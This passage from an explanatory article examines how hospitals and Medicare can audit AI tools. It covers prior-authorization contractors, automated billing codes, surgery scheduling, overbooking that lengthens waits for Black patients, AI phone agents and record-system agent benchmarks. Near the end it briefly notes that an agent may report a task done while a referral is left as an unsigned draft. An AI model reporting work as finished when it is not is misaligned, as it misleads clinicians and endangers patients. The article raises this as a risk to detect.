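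Delays are easier to judge. The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for records about the program and released about 1,000 pages. Contractors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. At the University of Washington's medical system, approvals that had taken one to three days took 15 to 20 days under WISeR, according to a report from Sen. Cantwell's office. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how common such suffering was. CMS could measure delays without sampling, because the contractors' systems should record when each request arrives and when it is answered.

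According to the same records, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, automatically approved all requests because its software was not ready. It had told CMS about a month before the launch that it would do this until it finished the missing functions. This was the safer way to handle the problem, since patients could still get treatment. Hospitals could likewise decide in advance what happens to each type of request when their own software breaks down.

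CMS reduces a contractor's pay if its decisions are slow or inaccurate, but EFF found that a poor quality score lowers the payment by only 5% to 10%. A contractor also keeps its fee for a wrong denial that nobody appeals. This is a good reason to have clinicians with no stake in the result check a random sample of denials, and to base more of the contractor's pay on what they find. The incentive does not prove that any contractor denied care to make money.

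WISeR also loosens review for providers with a good track record. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*, a notice from the Washington contractor, announces that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% became exempt for one year from June 1, 2026. An 80% rate is stronger evidence when it is based on more requests. A provider whose requests deserve approval only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten approved, but almost no chance of getting at least 80 of 100 approved. CMS should keep sampling exempt providers' claims, because a doctor who knows that nobody will check may request more.

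The program's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the launch document to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, according to Hanson, but a spending bill could still cut off the program's funding.

### Automated billing codes and confidence thresholds

Coders choose billing codes for diagnoses and procedures from lists with tens of thousands of entries. Automated coding software reads the patient's record and proposes codes, each with a confidence score. If every code on a claim scores above a threshold, the claim goes straight to the insurer. Otherwise, a coder checks it.

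A score of 95% is useful only if the software is right about 95% of the time when it gives that score. Suppose a hospital sends out 6,000 claims a month without a coder's review and expects 2% of them to be wrong. A coder who checks a random 300 should find about six errors. If the expected error rate is correct, there is only about a 2% chance of finding twelve or more, so a hospital that finds that many should raise the threshold or return to full review. As in other audits, the coder should not see the software's answers first.

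Independent figures for commercial products are scarce, and the published research describes older models. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai gave GPT-4 the official descriptions of codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 was exactly right for 46% of diagnosis codes in an older system, 34% in the current one and 50% of procedure codes. Newer models are much stronger, and a coding product can look up each code instead of recalling it, so these results are probably a poor guide to current software.

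*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (Edin et al., 2023) tested programs built for medical coding on hospital discharge summaries. The best program scored about 59% on current diagnosis codes, on a measure that penalizes both missing and unnecessary codes. All the programs did badly on rare codes, so a hospital should spot-check a larger share of the claims that contain them.

Human coders also make mistakes, so their codes are an imperfect standard for judging software. Burns and colleagues' 2012 review of British studies found a median accuracy of 83% for hospital discharge codes, with wide differences between studies. Someone other than the original coder should therefore settle disagreements between the coder and the software.

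Medicare already monitors billing by sampling claims. CMS examines tens of thousands of randomly chosen claims each year and estimated that 7.7% of traditional Medicare spending in fiscal year 2024, or about $31.7 billion, was improper. Most of that spending was classed as improper because documentation was missing or inadequate, so the figure does not measure fraud or wrong codes. The audit can estimate national improper spending well, but it includes too few claims from most hospitals to reveal a fault in one hospital's software.

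### Small errors in one direction

An accuracy rate treats a code that is too high the same as one that is too low. For the bill, the direction matters more than the total. Suppose software codes 200,000 Medicare clinic visits a year, and each error moves the visit up or down one level of payment, worth $40:

| | Software A | Software B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Visits coded too high | 4,000 | 6,000 |
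| Visits coded too low | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Net effect on Medicare spending | None | $160,000 a year too much |

Software B can arise without anyone intending it. If a vendor adjusts its product whenever hospitals complain about lost revenue, and nobody complains about overpayment, the errors will gradually shift toward overpayment.

A small audit may not detect this imbalance. In 300 claims from Software B, an auditor would expect nine codes that are too high and three that are too low. Even if errors were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. With 1,000 claims, the expected split is 30 to 10, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Audits should report the two kinds of error separately and combine results across months.

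A hospital's legal liability can far exceed the overpayment. A US hospital must return Medicare overpayments once it identifies them. If it reports its own violations through the inspector general's process, it cannot subtract the visits it billed too low, so with Software B it would owe $240,000 for each year. If the hospital acted knowingly, the False Claims Act allows triple damages plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. For 6,000 claims, the penalties alone could exceed $80 million, although actual settlements are usually much smaller. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard, so a hospital that stopped checking its codes and ignored warning signs could be liable even if nobody intended to overcharge.

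Some billing codes need more than spot-checking. In 2020 the inspector general reported on a random sample of 200 hospital claims that listed severe malnutrition, a diagnosis that can raise the payment for a stay. Hospitals had billed 173 incorrectly, and 164 of those errors led to overpayments totaling about $914,000. The inspector general estimated from this sample that Medicare had overpaid $1 billion in two years. A hospital could let software submit simple clinic claims but have a coder check every claim in which one added diagnosis raises the payment by thousands of dollars.

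### Operating rooms, beds and discharge

Scheduling differs from most of the earlier cases because hospitals soon learn how each prediction turned out. Operating room records include when each operation began and ended, so a hospital can compare every predicted time with the actual time without a human reviewer.

In one of the few randomized trials of scheduling software, Strömblad and colleagues (2021) assigned 683 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to have their operations scheduled using either a machine-learning prediction of how long surgery would take or the usual estimate. The software was off by an average of 59 minutes, compared with 72 for the usual method. Patients scheduled with the software waited about 16 minutes on average, compared with 49 for the others. This is good evidence that software can replace a person's estimate for the kinds of surgery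 in the trial, but a hospital with other surgeons and procedures would still need to check the predictions against its own cases.

The hospital should also check whether the errors are mostly in one direction. If the software underestimates the length of five consecutive operations by ten minutes each, the last patient starts 40 minutes late and the staff finish 50 minutes late. An average error of ten minutes would be harmless if the overestimates and underestimates balanced out.

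Bed assignment needs fixed rules as well as predictions. Software should never send a patient who needs heart monitoring to a ward without monitors, and it can check every assignment for this. Bed managers could then review a sample of the assignments that pass, along with every transfer within a day of admission, since an early transfer may mean the first bed was wrong.

The evidence for discharge planning is promising but weaker. Na and colleagues (2023) described software that predicts when patients will be ready to leave, which doctors and nurses used across a hospital network in Connecticut. The average stay fell by 0.67 days after the hospitals introduced it, but this was a comparison over time, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

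A shorter stay also helps only patients who are ready to leave. The hospital should track deaths, emergency visits and readmissions soon after discharge, but detecting a small change in these takes many patients. It would need about 20,600 discharges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in readmissions from 15% to 16%. Until the hospital has that evidence, a clinician should make every discharge decision, while software prepares the transport, equipment and follow-up bookings.

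### Overbooking and waits for Black patients

Clinics book extra patients because some do not come. Software can predict each patient's chance of missing an appointment, so the clinic can double-book the patients most likely to be absent. If two patients share a slot and each has a 40% chance of not coming, there is a 36% chance that both arrive and one must wait. For a patient who does come, there is a 60% chance that the other will come too.

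*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani et al., 2022) simulated the effects using real appointment data. Black patients in the data were more likely to miss appointments, so the software put them in overbooked slots more often. Under a standard scheduling method, Black patients would have waited about 30% longer than other patients. Even if the prediction was accurate for the group, it could penalize people who arrived on time. People often miss appointments because they lack transport or cannot leave work, and longer waits would give these patients another reason to stay away.

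Reviewers who read a random sample of individual bookings would miss this, because each double-booked patient did have a high predicted chance of not showing up, so every decision would look reasonable. The harm is visible only when someone compares average waits between groups.

Having the reviewers also record how long the sampled patients waited would help only a little. Suppose a quarter of a clinic's patients are Black and wait 26 minutes on average, while the others wait 20, and that waits have a standard deviation of 25 minutes. A sample of 100 visits would have only about an 18% chance of revealing a statistically significant difference, compared with more than 99% for all 2,000 of the month's visits.

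The clinic should therefore use all its visits to calculate each racial group's average wait, measured from the appointment time to when the clinician sees the patient. It should also compare the share of each group placed in double-booked slots. Most clinics already record these times, so the comparison takes almost no extra work. The clinic could repeat the calculation by language, disability and type of insurance to find other groups who wait longer. Under a return rule, it could suspend overbooking if the gap stays above a set number of minutes for two months.

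Samorani and colleagues also nearly eliminated the gap by having the software minimize the wait of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest, with little loss of efficiency for the clinic. Removing race from the prediction may not work as well, because past absences and other data can contain much of the same information.

A clinic could instead use the predictions to help patients attend. In a 2023 randomized trial at the MetroHealth system in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues had staff phone patients with a high predicted chance of missing their appointments. About 33% of them missed the appointment, compared with 36% of similar patients who did not get this call. Among Black patients, the calls reduced missed appointments from about 42% to 36%. A wrong prediction here leads only to an unnecessary phone call, so nobody needs to check individual predictions.

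### AI agents that telephone patients

Hospitals have begun to use AI for some of these calls. At UC San Diego Health, an AI agent calls patients before a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the upper gut. It takes details from the patient's record and explains the preparation, medications and logistics. Staff can review the results of each call, and nurses follow up with patients who need individual advice.

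The agent had completed more than 4,000 calls by May 2026, according to Healthmonix, an analytics company that summarized a conference talk by the hospital's chief health AI officer. Missed appointments fell from 10–15% to about 6%. Before launch, staff made more than 500 test calls and nurses tried to make the agent fail.

The improvement could be real, but the figures don't show how much of it the agent caused. The 6% could be misleading if it covers only patients who took the call. Suppose 60% of patients take the call and 6% of them miss their appointment, while 20% of the others miss theirs. The overall rate would then be 11.6%, no better than before. To measure the agent's effect, the hospital would have to compare everyone it tried to call with similar patients it didn't try to call.

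Atlantic Health in New Jersey built in such a comparison. An AI agent called about half of its colonoscopy patients and the rest got the usual contact, according to Justice's *How AI clears the way for colonoscopy screening*. In the first 30 days, 43% of those called answered and confirmed their identity. Previously, 20% of colonoscopies were cancelled, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Atlantic Health Implements AI Agents to Enhance Colonoscopy Patient Outreach*. Cancellations have reportedly fallen, but the hospital has not published the figures. It would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. Since only 43% answer, cancellations among them would have to drop by about 12 percentage points to produce that overall fall.

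The Atlantic agent can do limited damage because it answers questions from text that clinicians approved and does not book anything, but its advice about preparation can still be clinical. A patient who misunderstands when to stop a blood thinner could bleed or have a stroke. Staff should review every call in which a patient mentions a blood thinner or insulin before the patient acts on the advice, and they can sample calls that only confirm a time and place. Even if 500 test calls contained no dangerous advice, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 24 in 4,000 calls.

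Duke Cancer Institute is introducing an AI phone agent at its eight sites in North Carolina. In a pilot, the agent reduced the proportion of calls that went straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). This could free nurses for the patients who need them most, but a fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency, so the change helps only if the agent recognizes urgent calls. The institute could check this by counting emergency visits and hospital admissions within three days of the call among callers whom the agent did not send to a nurse.

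Vendors tend to report activity, such as the number of bookings. Sierra says its AI agent doubled mammogram bookings, but Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) notes that completed screenings are the next thing to measure. Montefiore, a New York health system, measured completion when it used AI to contact 2,400 patients who had missed colonoscopies. Becker's ASC's *AI helps double colonoscopy rates in underserved patients* reports that 25% of patients then had one. Some would probably have rebooked anyway, so Montefiore needed a comparison group too.

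### Agents that work in hospital records

Agents that carry out several steps in a record system have been tested much less in the field. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found relatively few studies of such agents in routine care. Most of the evidence comes from simulations.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) tests AI models on 100 tasks based on real consultations between doctors, using a working record system. Each task took an average of 27 actions, such as finding test results, ordering a scan and writing a plan. Grading programs then checked whether the right orders were in the record. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, but only 28% when it had to succeed at a task in three separate runs.

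These clinical tasks were harder than booking a visit, and stronger models have come out since May, so today's agents would probably do better. Still, the gap between the two scores shows that the agent was reliable at some tasks and poor at others. If each task had been equally likely to succeed, only about 10% would have succeeded three times in a row (0.46^3). A hospital might therefore find a few narrow tasks to hand over, but it would need many more than three runs to identify them, because three successes in a row are compatible with a success rate as low as 37%.

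*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) directly tests AI agents on administrative work. Its 135 tasks cover prior authorization, appeals against denials and orders for medical equipment, and agents have to use a simulated record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The agents fell well short of what the work demands.

Tests with tidy data can miss some practical failures. HealthRex's *SimEHR*, a simulated record system from the same Stanford group as PhysicianBench, makes an agent use a mouse and keyboard. The agent has to find the right tab, read scanned reports and sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft. An unsigned referral is a dangerous error because the agent may report that it has finished when the referral hasn't gone out. Software can check for unsigned drafts every day, so the hospital doesn't have to rely on a sample to find them.

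*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that tests should measure the safety of the process as well as the result. Such tests could detect, for example, an agent that opened the wrong patient's record along the way. UCHealth in Colorado keeps full logs of what its administrative agents do, gives them no access to ordering and can shut them down immediately. Its agents start in a silent mode and gain autonomy only after they prove accurate. A hospital that grants autonomy this way should set the required accuracy separately for each task, because booking follow-up visits well doesn't show that an agent can prepare an appeal.
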